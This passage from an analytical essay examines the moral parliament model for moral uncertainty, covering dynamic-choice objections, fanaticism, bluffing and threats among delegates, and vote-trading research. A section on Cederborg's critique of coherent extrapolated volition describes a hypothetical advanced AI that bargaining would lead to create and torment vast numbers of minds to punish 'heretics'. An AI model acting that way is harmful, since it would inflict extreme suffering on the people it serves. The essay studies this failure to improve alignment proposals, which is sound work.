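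Before she hears the argument, always choosing the bold option is worse than always choosing the safe one on both theories. If either theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so always choosing the bold option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on each theory, while always choosing the safe option is worth 4. This problem led Gustafsson to give up My Favourite Theory, and he shows that it also affects My Favourite Option and several methods that put the theories on an artificial common scale. In this example, what she learns oddly determines which choice she faces, but he also gives a more complicated case without this feature.

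She could avoid the loss by committing herself in advance to the safe option. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore new moral evidence, which doesn't seem conscientious, and that it is hard to see why a plan should have special authority because of when she made it. He also thinks that what a person ought to choose shouldn't depend on options she no longer has. This principle counts against having delegates bargain before they know which decisions will arise, because the person on her deathbed would then act on a deal about decisions that never came up.

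These objections are stronger when the person's beliefs have changed. If her credences are the same as when she made the plan, she isn't ignoring any moral evidence by sticking to it. But she still needs a reason to follow the plan when her present parliament would vote the other way.

### Newberry and Ord's dilemma

Newberry and Ord conclude that if the parliament decides narrow issues separately, it can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse on every theory than another available sequence. The problem shrinks as the person groups more decisions together and disappears if she settles everything in a single session. But that session would be so complex that it would give her little or no practical guidance.

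Deciding every issue in a single session is difficult, partly because there are so many combinations to consider. Ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, and thirty have more than a billion. The person would also need to know what options she will have decades from now, and how much will be at stake under each theory. A single session does, however, avoid the charge that she has divided up her life arbitrarily.

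The same choice of scope arises for versions of Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness that rescale the theories' numbers to have the same spread. If the person measures the spread over only the options in front of her, the results depend on how she divides up her decisions. If she measures it over all possible options, she has the weighting problem described earlier.

Newberry and Ord say a person should use common sense about when to convene her parliament. She might do so, for example, when the moral stakes are more than trivial and the options are fairly well defined. They note that papers on moral uncertainty typically describe situations of this kind. They add that if the parliament is the right response to moral uncertainty, it may strictly be right to apply it to every decision, but this would be very difficult in practice.

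This covers when to convene the parliament but not how many decisions to put before it. The papers also tend to describe single decisions, like Kira's dinner, where a small delegation has little to trade. If she follows their examples closely, she will lose many of the bargains that make the parliament attractive.

### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Newberry and Ord also argue that avoiding fanaticism almost requires inconsistency. They rely on a result from Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) develops this result with a story about a dying person. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and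 lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and she dies that night.

Theories of how to value uncertain prospects can treat these exchanges in three ways. On a timid theory, she may refuse one of the exchanges to avoid a tiny fall in the probability of the payoff, however much the payoff would increase. On a reckless theory, she should give up the original year for the final ticket. On a non-transitive theory, every exchange is an improvement, but the final ticket is not better than the first. These are the only options, because if every exchange is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final ticket must be better than the original.

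We can construct a similar series for a moral parliament of a thousand delegates, each representing a different theory, who all value an option at 1. Each proposed change makes the option worthless to one delegate who still values it and ten times as valuable to the others who do. The first change passes by 999 votes to 1. The six-hundredth passes by 400 to 1, with 599 delegates abstaining because the option is already worthless to them. But in a vote between the original option and the result of the six hundred changes, the original wins by 600 to 400. The parliament keeps a shrinking minority with rising stakes from deciding the matter, but its verdicts are non-transitive.

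Beckstead and Thomas also give an argument about moral uncertainty that doesn't depend on how a person divides up her decisions. Suppose she ranks gambles by expected utility, as does every theory she has some credence in, each with its own utility function. Suppose also that she prefers one option to another whenever at least one theory rates it better and none rates it worse. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with a positive weight on each. A reckless theory's utility function has no upper limit, so if any of the theories is reckless, her utility function has no upper limit either and she is reckless too, however little credence she gives that theory.

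A person can therefore avoid recklessness only by giving up one of these assumptions or by having no credence in any reckless theory, and Beckstead and Thomas find the second option hard to defend. Even in a single session covering her whole life, if the parliament always reached agreements that respected unanimous preferences, her choices could not follow expected utility theory. The way the Nash formula favors certain lotteries already suggested this.

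Beckstead's result weakens the objection that the parliament is inconsistent, since every alternative has a serious drawback. But it doesn't show that each inconsistency is worth accepting. The three charities form a cycle without any enormous stakes or tiny credences, so avoiding fanaticism doesn't justify the person's loss of £3,000. Newberry and Ord suggest in a footnote that timid approaches to moral uncertainty may be worth exploring.

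### How broad a session needs to be

To get a majority of the votes, a minority view needs a session with enough other issues to bring it under the limit worked out earlier, but the session need not cover the person's whole life. In the original ten-decision example, a session on meat and one other decision is enough. If the permissive delegates value meat at 20, the strict delegates need all nine other decisions in the session, because with only eight they can get at most a tie. The limit is stricter for smaller delegations, so less probable views need broader sessions.

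The mix of issues also matters. One of Newberry and Ord's possible sessions covers what to have for dinner in general. This would keep a person's dinners consistent, but it may give the strict delegates very little. If they object equally to meat at every dinner, and the permissive delegates care equally about every dinner, neither side has a minor issue to trade for a major one. Over ten dinners, the strict delegates could at most exchange their votes on nine for a sure win on the tenth, which is no better than their existing 10% chance at each.

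The strict delegates do better if some dinners matter more to the permissive delegates than others. Suppose the permissive delegates value meat at 11 for a feast and at 1 for each of nine ordinary dinners. Without a deal, they expect 0.9 × 20 = 18. They would do equally well if they were certain to win the feast and seven ordinary dinners, so they could concede up to two meatless dinners. That is twice as many as the strict delegates could expect without a deal, but the person would still eat meat at the other eight. To do much better, the strict delegates need something else to trade, such as votes on how the person spends her money or time.

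A person should also group decisions that affect one another. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion imagined two bills, one declaring that cows are people and the other that we shouldn't eat people. A delegate who opposes eating humans but not cows would support the second bill only if the first failed, so the delegate can't know how to vote on the second until the first is settled.

Delegates could also trade votes across sessions if they kept their promises. Without such promises, the person can influence the verdict by choosing which decisions to include in a session. When the permissive delegates value meat at 20, leaving out one unrelated decision can let her eat it. A fixed schedule, such as a session every January on all the disputed decisions she expects that year, would stop her from choosing the grouping after seeing what verdict it would produce. But in a year with only one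 such decision, the more probable theory would still win.

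## Delegates who bluff, threaten or want to cause harm

So far, the delegates have been truthful about their values and have traded only votes they would otherwise have cast for their own side. Human negotiators are often less scrupulous. Delegates could bluff by overstating how much they care about issues on which they plan to trade away their votes. They could threaten to do something they would never otherwise do, and offer to refrain in exchange for concessions. They could also introduce a motion just to win concessions for withdrawing it.

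The ten-decision example, with the permissive delegates valuing meat at 20, gives a small case of each. The numbers are again illustrative.

### Bluffing

Honest delegates could agree to switch anywhere from 1 to 45 votes on meat to the strict side in return for its votes on the nine other decisions. Suppose the strict delegates value each of those nine decisions at 1 but claim to value each at 45. If the claim were true, they would lose 0.1 × 9 × 45 = 40.5 by giving up their 10% chance on each of the nine, and they would need at least 41 votes on meat to make up for it. If the permissive delegates believe the claim, they conclude that any deal must involve between 41 and 45 votes. Even 41 votes would give the strict side a majority, so the lie would lead the person to give up meat.

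The same false claim also works against the bargaining formula. Starting from the random dictator point, the formula gives her a 15% chance of abstaining if both sides report honestly and a 51% chance if the strict side makes the claim.

A bluff that is too extreme can also prevent a deal. If the strict delegates claim to value each of the nine decisions at more than 50, no deal appears to suit both sides, and the strict view loses all ten votes. The permissive delegates can bluff too. If they claim to value meat at 40, they can offer at most 22 votes while the strict side insists on 41. The talks fail, although dozens of possible deals would have benefited both sides.

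One contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* expected every rational delegate to exaggerate as much as possible. If positions on an issue run from 0 to 1, a delegate gets more in return for moving from 0 to 1 than from 0.45 to 1, so delegates would claim to be at 0 or 1 on every issue. Every trade would then be one vote for one vote, and delegates would trade away their votes on every issue except the one they cared about most. Another contributor replied that in an imaginary parliament we can simply decree that delegates show their true values, and saw no disadvantage in doing so.

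### Threats and motions for sale

We can add an eleventh decision to the example, whether the person stays in touch with her family. Both views favor staying in touch. Breaking off contact would be worth −500 on the permissive view and −5 on the strict view. The strict delegates announce that they will vote for breaking off contact unless the permissive delegates concede the decision on meat outright. They offer nothing else and will go on contesting the other nine decisions.

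The permissive side would lose an expected 0.1 × 500 = 50 under the threat. It loses only 0.9 × 20 = 18 by conceding meat, so it concedes.

A strict delegate could get the same result by proposing a motion. Suppose nobody had planned to discuss whether the person should give up her car. The strict view mildly favours her doing so, at a value of 1, while the permissive view would count it as a loss of 200. Once the motion is on the agenda, the permissive side faces an expected loss of 20, so it is willing to concede on meat if the strict side withdraws the motion.

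| | Strict view's expected total | Permissive view's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | 10.9 | 99 |
| Vote trade in which 20 delegates switch on meat | 30 | 104 |
| Permissive side gives in to the threat | 100.9 | 81 |
| Strict side carries out the threat | 10.4 | 49 |
| Permissive side pays for the car motion's withdrawal | 100.9 | 81 |
| Car motion goes to a vote | 11 | 79 |

A vote trade leaves both sides better off than if nobody had negotiated, while a threat or a motion for sale leaves the permissive side worse off by 18. The strict delegates could also introduce another motion the next day.

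A minority has nothing to trade on issues where it agrees with the majority, as long as delegates are honest. If they can make threats, those votes become the minority's most valuable ones, because the two sides may share interests far more important than anything they disagree about.

Both tactics work only because the delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the problem of threats early on, and a contributor to the LessWrong discussion said that other delegates would "desperately buy" the votes of anyone who threatened to vote against something important. The contributor thought the parliament might need some threshold to make a lone objector harmless, but a threshold would also make a small delegation's honest offers worthless.

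Adding or reordering motions can change the result even if nobody makes a concession. Another contributor imagined a parliament of total utilitarians and egoists deciding how much of a person's income to donate and whether she should treat the people around her selflessly. If the delegates report only rankings, anyone can shift the compromise by proposing an extra option, such as donating 39.9% and otherwise living selfishly. If the parliament votes on bills in a fixed order, delegates also have a reason to bargain over the order.

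### What the theorems on honest voting cover

Delegates might vote dishonestly even without negotiating. In the example of Kira's dinner, the pork pie wins a plurality vote because the No Pork delegates choose the curry while the 30 Vertebrate Welfare delegates choose the linguine, their favourite. The Vertebrate Welfare delegates could vote for the curry instead, which would then win by 60 to 40.

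Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a theorem about voting rules that pick one winner from ranked ballots without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, then either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

Under majority voting with only two options, as in the meat vote, delegates have no reason to vote for the option they like less unless they have made a deal. The pretended lottery has the same effect with three or more options, because a vote counts the same however the others vote. Without negotiation, every delegate does best to vote for their favourite.

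Gibbard showed in 1977 that a voting rule that never rewards a false ranking, even one that uses chance, must be a random mixture of rules that each either depend on a single voter's ballot or can choose only between two fixed options. If there are at least three options and the rule must never pick one when every voter prefers another, only random dictator lotteries qualify. A theorist who wants honest ballots therefore has a good reason to choose the lottery.

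However, this result applies to voters who each fill in a ballot alone, not to delegates who trade votes. In the bluffing example, every delegate votes as agreed, and the lie comes earlier, during the talks.

The 1973 result is more relevant to a parliament that negotiates, because Gibbard proved it for any procedure in which the participants' choices determine the outcome, and we can count the talks as part of the procedure. So no bargaining procedure can make honesty the best strategy for delegates of every possible view, unless it uses chance or lets one delegate dictate the outcome. Neither theorem helps with motions for sale, because both assume a fixed list of possible outcomes.

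### Designing better delegates

Bostrom and Ord wanted to assume away some features of real parliaments, including blackmail, but Bostrom admitted that "we don't have a full specification of this". Newberry and Ord suggest in a footnote that a theorist could also assume away the incentives to misrepresent preferences that Gibbard and Satterthwaite identified, just as she can stipulate that the delegates never learn the real voting rule.

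This is a reasonable way to deal with bluffing. Delegates have no values beyond those of the theory they represent, so a theorist who knows the theory can read off the numbers without asking them. (She does need the theory to supply numbers, but bargaining requires that anyway.)

To ban threats, she needs to distinguish them from hard bargains. One test is whether failed talks would leave the other side worse off than if nobody had negotiated. The strict delegates might say they will keep contesting the nine other decisions unless they get 45 votes on meat. This is a hard bargain, because if the talks fail, the permissive side still has the 99 it would have had anyway. What the strict side said about the family is a threat, because carrying it out would leave the permissive side with 49.

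The test depends on what would happen without negotiation. The assumption here is that everyone would vote for their own side and a lottery would decide. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion saw no way to justify any other starting point, since the parliament's rules already determine what happens without a trade. Another suggested starting from the life of a typical person who is kind to her family, gives something to good causes, tells white lies and doesn't murder anyone.

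If the person's ordinary life follows the permissive view on all ten decisions, the permissive side starts with 110 and must give up 11 to get the strict delegates to leave her life mostly alone. The same deal, 45 votes on meat in return for the other nine decisions, is therefore extortion if we start from her ordinary life, though it is an even exchange if we start from the lottery.

The car motion raises the same difficulty. The strict delegates would sincerely vote for it, so their conduct looks legitimate if the car belongs on the agenda and like extortion if it doesn't. The model has no rule for setting the agenda.

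A theorist can therefore distinguish threats from hard bargains by picking any default, but she needs a theory of fair defaults to justify the distinction. The theories in the parliament may disagree about what is fair.

Defenders can reply that the delegates are imaginary, so we can design them however we like. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion suggested that delegates need no intelligence at all and could follow a fixed algorithm for accepting deals. Another saw an advantage in giving delegates few chances to plead, deceive or frame issues favourably, because the hard moral reasoning would then happen within each theory.

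But these assumptions then strongly affect the parliament's moral conclusions. The wording of the ban on threats determines whether the permissive side is entitled to 99 or 110, and so whether the strict view can win on meat at all. Each assumption also weakens the case for using a parliament as the model. Bostrom defended the loosely specified version partly by arguing that we have substantial intuitions about how actual parliaments work. Those intuitions come from parliaments whose members bluff and threaten, so they are a poorer guide to one whose members can't.

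### Delegates who sincerely want harm

Even a ban on bluffs and threats would not affect a delegate whose theory really recommends hurting people. Whether a vote trade is possible depends on how each side ranks the issues, regardless of whether its aims are kind or cruel. If the ten strict delegates instead represented a view on which the person ought to torment her neighbour, they could bargain on the same terms.

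A cruel view may even gain more from vote trading than a kind one. A minority's bargaining power depends on V, the value the majority puts on the other issues, and if the minority wants something the majority dreads, V is enormous. The majority will then give up a great deal for votes the minority would otherwise cast for cruelty. The arithmetic is the same as in the threat about the person's family, but here the delegates would vote for the harm even if nobody could offer them anything to stop, so this isn't blackmail by the test based on the lottery.

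Thomas Cederborg (2023) developed this objection in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a LessWrong post about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an extremely advanced AI. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky says the AI should do what existing people would want if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better, so far as most of them would want the same things. He also mentions Bostrom's model as a way for a small group with strong preferences to prevail. A few people who strongly objected to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, since most people would presumably gain little from it once such an AI exists.

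Cederborg considers a version in which every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly. The delegates vote once on what kind of AI to build next, and they believe a lottery will decide the outcome. A small number of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. This is their sincere moral view, not a bargaining tactic. They would still trade a small chance of this maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.

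The fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless most of the heretics' delegates agree to vote for the lesser one. The heretics' delegates agree because they think even a small chance of the maximum punishment is worse than a large chance of the lesser one. According to Cederborg, the only limit on the lesser punishment is that a clever AI must be able to think of something far worse. In his example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible. It subjects these minds to the worst treatment the heretic can comprehend for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

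Suppose one delegate in a hundred is a fanatic. The heretics value an ordinary future at 0, the lesser punishment at −5 and the maximum punishment at −1,000, while the fanatic values the same outcomes at 0, 60 and 100. The delegates believe that without a deal the fanatic has a 1% chance of getting the maximum punishment, so the heretics expect −10 and the fanatic expects 1. If everyone votes for the lesser punishment, the heretics get −5 and the fanatic gets 60. Both sides prefer this, so the AI inflicts the lesser punishment. But if the talks had failed, the ordinary future would have won by 99 votes to 1, so the heretics accept a terrible outcome to avoid a risk that isn't real.

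Cederborg acknowledges that his example depends on the pretended lottery. He answers that without the lottery, any united majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

The example also depends on how the deal divides the gains. With these numbers, the fanatic would gain even if only one heretic agreed to vote for the lesser punishment. The lesser punishment would then have two votes, which the fanatic would value at 0.02 × 60 = 1.2, and would lose the actual count by 98 to 2. Most of the heretics have to vote for the lesser punishment only if the fanatic bargains very well or barely prefers the certainty of that punishment to a small chance of the maximum one.

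### Replies to Cederborg

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. Suppose 1% of people would prefer to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Heaven is worth 1, nothing 0 and Hell −100. Yudkowsky says this group could "steal the entire future" if negotiations started from the random dictator point. For everyone else, having no deal is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so they would give up everything to get a deal. He concluded negotiations should not start from that point. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see this, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement the proposal.

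This group could demand at most the entire future, and it might get much less. Suppose its members value controlling all the world's resources as highly as they value Hell. Starting from the random dictator point, the weighted Nash formula gives them about 2% of the resources. If Hell is 10,000 times as bad as Heaven is good, the same formula gives them everything. If the disagreement point is that nobody gets anything, they receive 1% no matter how bad Hell is. Yudkowsky's remedy therefore works in this case, but it brings back the question of which default is fair.

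Readers of Cederborg's post offered several other replies. One reader argued that true fanatics are rare and that minds designed for well-being could probably suffer only about as much as they could be happy. If Hell were only as bad as Heaven is good, having no deal would be worth 0.98 to the other 99%, and they would concede at most 2% of what they could have had. The reply is good if the claim about designed minds is true, but the reader was not very confident of that claim.

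The same reader guessed that nobody would still favour eternal torture after full reflection, and suggested excluding the fanatics if some people did. Excluding people could make it harder to agree on a goal for the AI and might even lead to war, but the reader thought fanatics were too unpopular for this to matter. Cederborg answers that the bargaining would then favour whoever in the remaining group was most determined to hurt others. In his example, a man wants everyone else punished but would accept extra resources instead, and the more hateful he is, the more resources he receives.

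Cederborg also compares two animal rights activists. Todd opposes all suffering, while Jeff, once he learns that other people won't adopt his morality, wants them punished for it. The two are practically indistinguishable in political debate, but Jeff would have far more power in the negotiations. This undermines the reassuring example on the Arbital page, because the activists with the most influence might be those who care more about punishing people than about protecting animals.

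Another possible reply is that there may be a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone. Cederborg agrees that the heretics would not accept the lesser punishment if it were already close to that limit. He doubts that it would be, because he assumes that the victim has to be able to understand the lesser punishment, while an AI devising the maximum punishment would have no such restriction.

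He also gives a case that doesn't depend on comparing two extreme punishments. In it, half the heretics would convert to avoid punishment and half would refuse. The fanatics agree to spare the converts if the converts vote to punish the rest. If fanatics are 1% of the population, they and the converts together have 50.5% of the votes, so the punishment wins the actual count as well as the imagined lottery.

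Cederborg's own remedy is for the AI to ignore any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for her well-being or she would approve of the AI taking it into account. The heretics would not approve of the AI counting the fanatics' wish to punish them, so the heretics' delegates would have nothing to fear. Cederborg says an AI built this way could no longer be described as doing what a group wants, and he considers that change necessary.

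The danger is smaller when the parliament represents one person's moral uncertainty, because she can't create Hell and her worst options are limited by what one person can do. Cederborg's rule would also have a bigger drawback for her. Many people have some credence in a theory of justice on which murderers deserve punishment whether or not it does them any good. If a murderer objected, the rule would prevent that theory's delegates from voting to punish him. It would exclude the fanatics, but it would also decide, before the parliament met, whether retribution is ever right.

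## Whether the bargains last

Deals can fail even when the delegates are honest and their aims are harmless. Other delegates may respond with more trades, and a delegate who gives up votes today may wait years for the promised concession. Economists and political scientists have studied how voters in committees and legislatures react to one another's vote trades, also called logrolling.

### Trades that leave everyone worse off

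The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for vote trading in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They argued that trading, unlike a simple majority vote, lets a minority win on an issue it cares about intensely, and they expected trading to leave voters better off.

*Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) describes a kind of case where vote trading does improve welfare. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that each of three voters has a project worth 3 to its backer and −1 to each of the other two. If they vote on the projects separately, each project fails by two votes to one. If they agree to pass all three, each voter gains 3 − 2 = 1.

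Trading can also leave every voter worse off, as the political scientists Riker and Brams showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973). Their example, which Casella and Macé reproduce, has three voters and six proposals. The table gives each proposal's value to each voter if it passes. A proposal that fails is worth 0.

| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
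| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

Without trading, every proposal passes by two votes to one. But Voter 2 dislikes Y more than she likes X, and Voter 3 dislikes X more than he likes Y. Voter 2 therefore gives Voter 3 her vote on X in return for his vote on Y. X and Y now have two votes against them each, so both fail. Voters 1 and 2 then make the same kind of trade over W and Z, and Voters 1 and 3 do so over T and V.

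| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After Voters 2 and 3 trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After Voters 1 and 2 trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After Voters 1 and 3 trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade gives each trader 2 points and costs the third voter 6. Every voter trades twice and is left out once, so each ends up 2 points worse off than if nobody had traded. Refusing to trade doesn't help. If Voter 1 stays out after X and Y have failed, the other two can swap votes on W and V as well, which leaves them with 5 each and Voter 1 with −8.

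Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for a society but that systematic trading can make everyone worse off. Uslaner and Davis found in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1975) that this paradox also arises when a decision needs unanimous support.

The ten-decision example avoids the paradox because it has only two theories, so no trade leaves anyone out. With three or more theories the paradox can arise, and the pretended lottery doesn't prevent it. Suppose the three voters are theories with 33 delegates each. Before any trades, every proposal has a two-thirds chance of passing, so the expected value for each theory is 2/3 × 2 = 1.33. After the three swaps, every proposal has a one-third chance, and the expected value for each theory falls to 0.67. When the parliament counts the votes, all six proposals fail by 66 to 33. This outcome is worse on every theory than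 if the delegates had never traded.

If all 99 delegates negotiated together, they could agree to pass all six proposals, which would be worth 2 to each theory. Newberry and Ord give the delegates time to make deals but don't say whether they bargain in pairs or all together.

### When trading stops

Riker and Brams suspected that trading might never reach a stable outcome unless the rules limited it. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, worked out when it does. In their model, voters exchange votes like paper ballots, so nobody can break a deal. A group trades only if an immediate vote would then leave every member better off. An allocation of votes is stable when no group can make such a trade.

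Their argument gives each voter a score, found by multiplying the votes she holds on each proposal by how much she cares about it and adding up the results. In each of Riker and Brams's swaps, each trader gave up a vote on a proposal whose importance to her was 2 for a vote on one whose importance was 4, so both scores rose by 2. Scores have a ceiling because the number of votes is fixed. So if voters trade only in pairs, and trade only the votes needed to change a result, trading has to stop, whatever the order of the trades.

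Larger groups can trade votes in a cycle. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, Voters 1 to 4 each gain 2 from a different favourite proposal and lose 1 from each of the other three, while Voters 5 to 7 gain 1 from every proposal. All four proposals pass by 4 to 3, which leaves each of Voters 1 to 4 with −1. These four trade votes so that all the proposals fail, which gives each of them 0. Voters 1 and 2 then swap their votes back and revive their own favourites, which gives them 1 each and leaves Voters 3 and 4 with −2 each. Voters 3 and 4 do the same, so all four proposals pass again.

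Some sequence of trades always leads from the starting allocation of votes to a stable one. If every available trade has some chance of happening, the voters eventually reach a stable allocation.

If any group of voters may trade, including the whole committee, every stable outcome is efficient, meaning that no alternative is better for one voter without being worse for another. If only pairs may trade, the outcome can be worse for everyone than no trading, as in Riker and Brams's example. But efficiency doesn't protect a minority. The outcome that gives −8 points to Voter 1 and 5 points each to Voters 2 and 3 is stable and efficient, although Voter 1 loses 10 points compared with no trading.

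Buchanan and Tullock also claimed that trading would lead voters to the outcome that a majority prefers to every other, if there is one. Casella and Palfrey show that this is guaranteed only when there are three voters or two proposals. A minority view in the moral parliament needs trading to lead to a different outcome. In the ten-decision example, ninety delegates would rather win all ten decisions, worth 91 to them, than accept the swap, worth 90.

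Casella and Palfrey's voters consider only the immediate effect of a trade, while imaginary delegates could foresee every later effect. In the version of foresight that Casella and Macé discuss, this makes things worse, because voters who look ahead to the final outcome sometimes have no path to a stable allocation. Casella and Macé caution that this result depends on how one defines foresight. A theorist could set a deadline for the negotiations, but in a case like the seven-voter example, the outcome would then depend on who traded last.

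Some versions of the parliament also give each theory its own money, which delegates could use to buy votes. Results for human voters are mostly discouraging. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, found that if any votes change hands in a market on a single yes-or-no issue, one voter ends up deciding it. Welfare is lower than under simple majority voting if there are enough voters, or if the strength of their preferences isn't distributed too unevenly. Casella, Palfrey and Turban, in *Vote Trading with and without Party Leaders*, found that the minority wins too rarely when group leaders arrange the trades and too often in an open market. As with storable votes, these welfare judgments depend on comparing different people's gains.

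### Trading in the laboratory

In *Trading Votes for Votes* (2017), Casella and Palfrey tested their theory on 85 Columbia University students. The students sat in committees of five that decided two or three issues. Each student started with one vote on every issue and could see how many points each result was worth to every member. Points converted into cash at the end of the session.

Trading lasted two or three minutes, with ten extra seconds after each deal. Anyone could offer a vote on one issue in return for a vote on another. When someone accepted, the computer showed the proposer how the swap would change the result and asked for confirmation. About a third of the accepted offers were not confirmed. When trading closed, the computer cast all the votes.

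Students made an average of 2.25 to 3 trades per round. Trading stopped at a stable allocation in 76% of rounds with two issues and 64% of rounds with three. Simulated random trades ended further from stability, though even a random trade can produce a stable allocation by chance. The theory also predicted which roles would gain or lose votes on which issues, and average holdings moved in the predicted direction in all 29 cases. The shifts were smaller than predicted, with students holding an average of 1.43 votes where the theory predicted 2.07.

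The theory was less successful at predicting the committees' decisions, which were often the same as they would have been without trading. Many trades gave the traders more votes on the issues they cared about most without changing any result. Casella and Palfrey suggest that the students were being prudent, but their trades clearly did not fit the idea that they were fully farsighted.

Students in the experiment could see everyone's values on a screen and still often left the result unchanged. Someone who has to imagine delegates trading on behalf of moral theories, with much vaguer numbers, may also miss good deals, and will then tend to do what the majority wanted anyway. The experiment can't show how ideal delegates would behave, because a theorist stipulates their values and skill.

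### Paying now and collecting later

The students couldn't break a deal because the computer transferred the votes as soon as they agreed. But delegates can break their promises when decisions are spread over time.

Suppose the person in the ten-decision example faces her decisions one at a time, and meat comes last. The strict delegates vote with the permissive side on the other nine, as agreed. By then they have no concessions left to withhold. The permissive delegates can break their promise and vote to eat meat, which gives them an expected value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 instead of 0.

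The prospect of future deals can lead delegates to keep their promises. Casella and Macé describe a model by Carrubba and Volden in which legislators support one another's projects as long as they are patient enough, because anyone who stops loses the others' support later. Suppose the same ten decisions come up every year, and the strict delegates would never trade again after a broken promise. The swap is worth 8.1 a year to the permissive delegates, who would gain 0.9 by breaking their promise. If the chance of another year is always d, the expected value of future swaps is 8.1 × d/(1 − d), which is at least 0.9 when d is 10% or more.

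Promises are much more fragile when a minority view has bargained so well that the majority has conceded nearly as much as it is willing to. If meat is worth 20 to the permissive side and 41 of its delegates agree to switch, the deal improves its total by only 0.8 a year, from 99 to 99.8. Breaking the deal would gain it 8.2 (0.41 × 20), so the permissive side keeps its word only if the chance of another year is at least 91%.

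People are also less reliable about repaying favours later in a series of votes. Casella and Macé report experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy in which people voted on a series of issues and could help one another in the hope of a favour in return. Voters approved issues near the start more often than those near the end. When someone could choose the order, they put their own issues first.

A theorist can stipulate that imaginary delegates keep their promises, but the person still has to act on them. Newberry and Ord leave open when a moral parliament may repeal its earlier policies, which matters a great deal to a minority view. Suppose the strict delegates gave up their votes on which house the person should buy in return for her giving up meat. She has to keep avoiding meat at every meal, and the ninety permissive delegates could propose a repeal at any session. The strict delegates couldn't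 get their votes on the house back so easily.

A ban on repeals would protect the strict view, but it would also bind the person for life to a bargain she made at twenty-five. Without a ban, a minority view's delegates do better to ask for something the person can't undo, such as a donation, than for a change in how she lives.

### When the person changes her mind

Lloyd gives the fullest account of bargains between moral theories over time. The representatives in his property model can also sign contracts about future choices. For example, a person has 50% credence in each of two theories, with 100 units to spend now on D or E and another 100 to spend later on E or F. One theory values a unit of D at 10, E at 2 and F at 1, while the other values D at 1, E at 2 and F at 10.

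If the representatives spend their shares separately, she buys 50 units of D and 50 of E now, and 50 of E and 50 of F later, which is worth 750 on each theory. If they sign a contract to spend everything on D now and everything on F later, the result is worth 1,100 on each. The representative of the theory that favours F gives up its share now and benefits later, as the strict delegates did when meat came last.

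But her credences may change before the second date. Lloyd argues that a theory she has largely abandoned should lose most of its influence over her decisions, because otherwise "the dead hand of her past credences" would govern what she does. He proposes that at each date she work out what the representatives would have agreed to if she had always had her present credences and evidence, and then do what that agreement requires at that date.

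Lloyd gives no figures for a change of credence, but we can apply his rule to this example. If she spends the first 100 units on D and her credence in the theory that favours F then falls to 10%, the original contract would give F all 100 of the later units. If she ignored the past, F would get 10. Under Lloyd's rule, we imagine that this theory had owned only 10 units at each date. It could have given D its 10 units at the first date in return for a total of between about 11 and 90 units for F at the second. Under his rule for dividing the gains, F gets the midpoint, about 51.

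This seems a reasonable compromise, but a minority view's representatives can't count on getting everything they bargained for, so they should seek it early if they expect their view to lose credence. Lloyd's representatives wouldn't see the need, because each is certain that its own theory is true.

The rule works less well when new evidence is about the world rather than morality. In another of Lloyd's cases, a person whose credence is split evenly between two theories has 100 units to spend now on G or H, and a 20% chance of receiving another 100 to spend on I or J. On one theory, each unit spent on J is very bad, with a value of −16. That theory's representative gives up its preferred spending now in return for a promise that, if the money arrives, about 25 of the other theory's 50 units will go to I instead of J.

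If the money does arrive, Lloyd says she should act as if the representatives had known all along that it was coming. With that knowledge, they would have agreed to move only about 5 units from J to I. But this undermines the insurance. Compared with having no contract, the insured theory loses 50 under either contract if the money never comes. If the money does come, the theory gains about 379 under the original contract but only about 36 under the revised one. With an 80% chance that the money never comes and a 20% chance that it does, the theory gains about 36 on average under the original contract and loses about 33 under the revised one.

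The representative would never have agreed to those terms in advance. It signs only because Lloyd stipulates that the representatives expect their contracts to be strictly enforced. That belief is false, much like the delegates' belief in the lottery. It would be more consistent to revise a contract when the person's moral credences change but to honour it when the event it covers happens.

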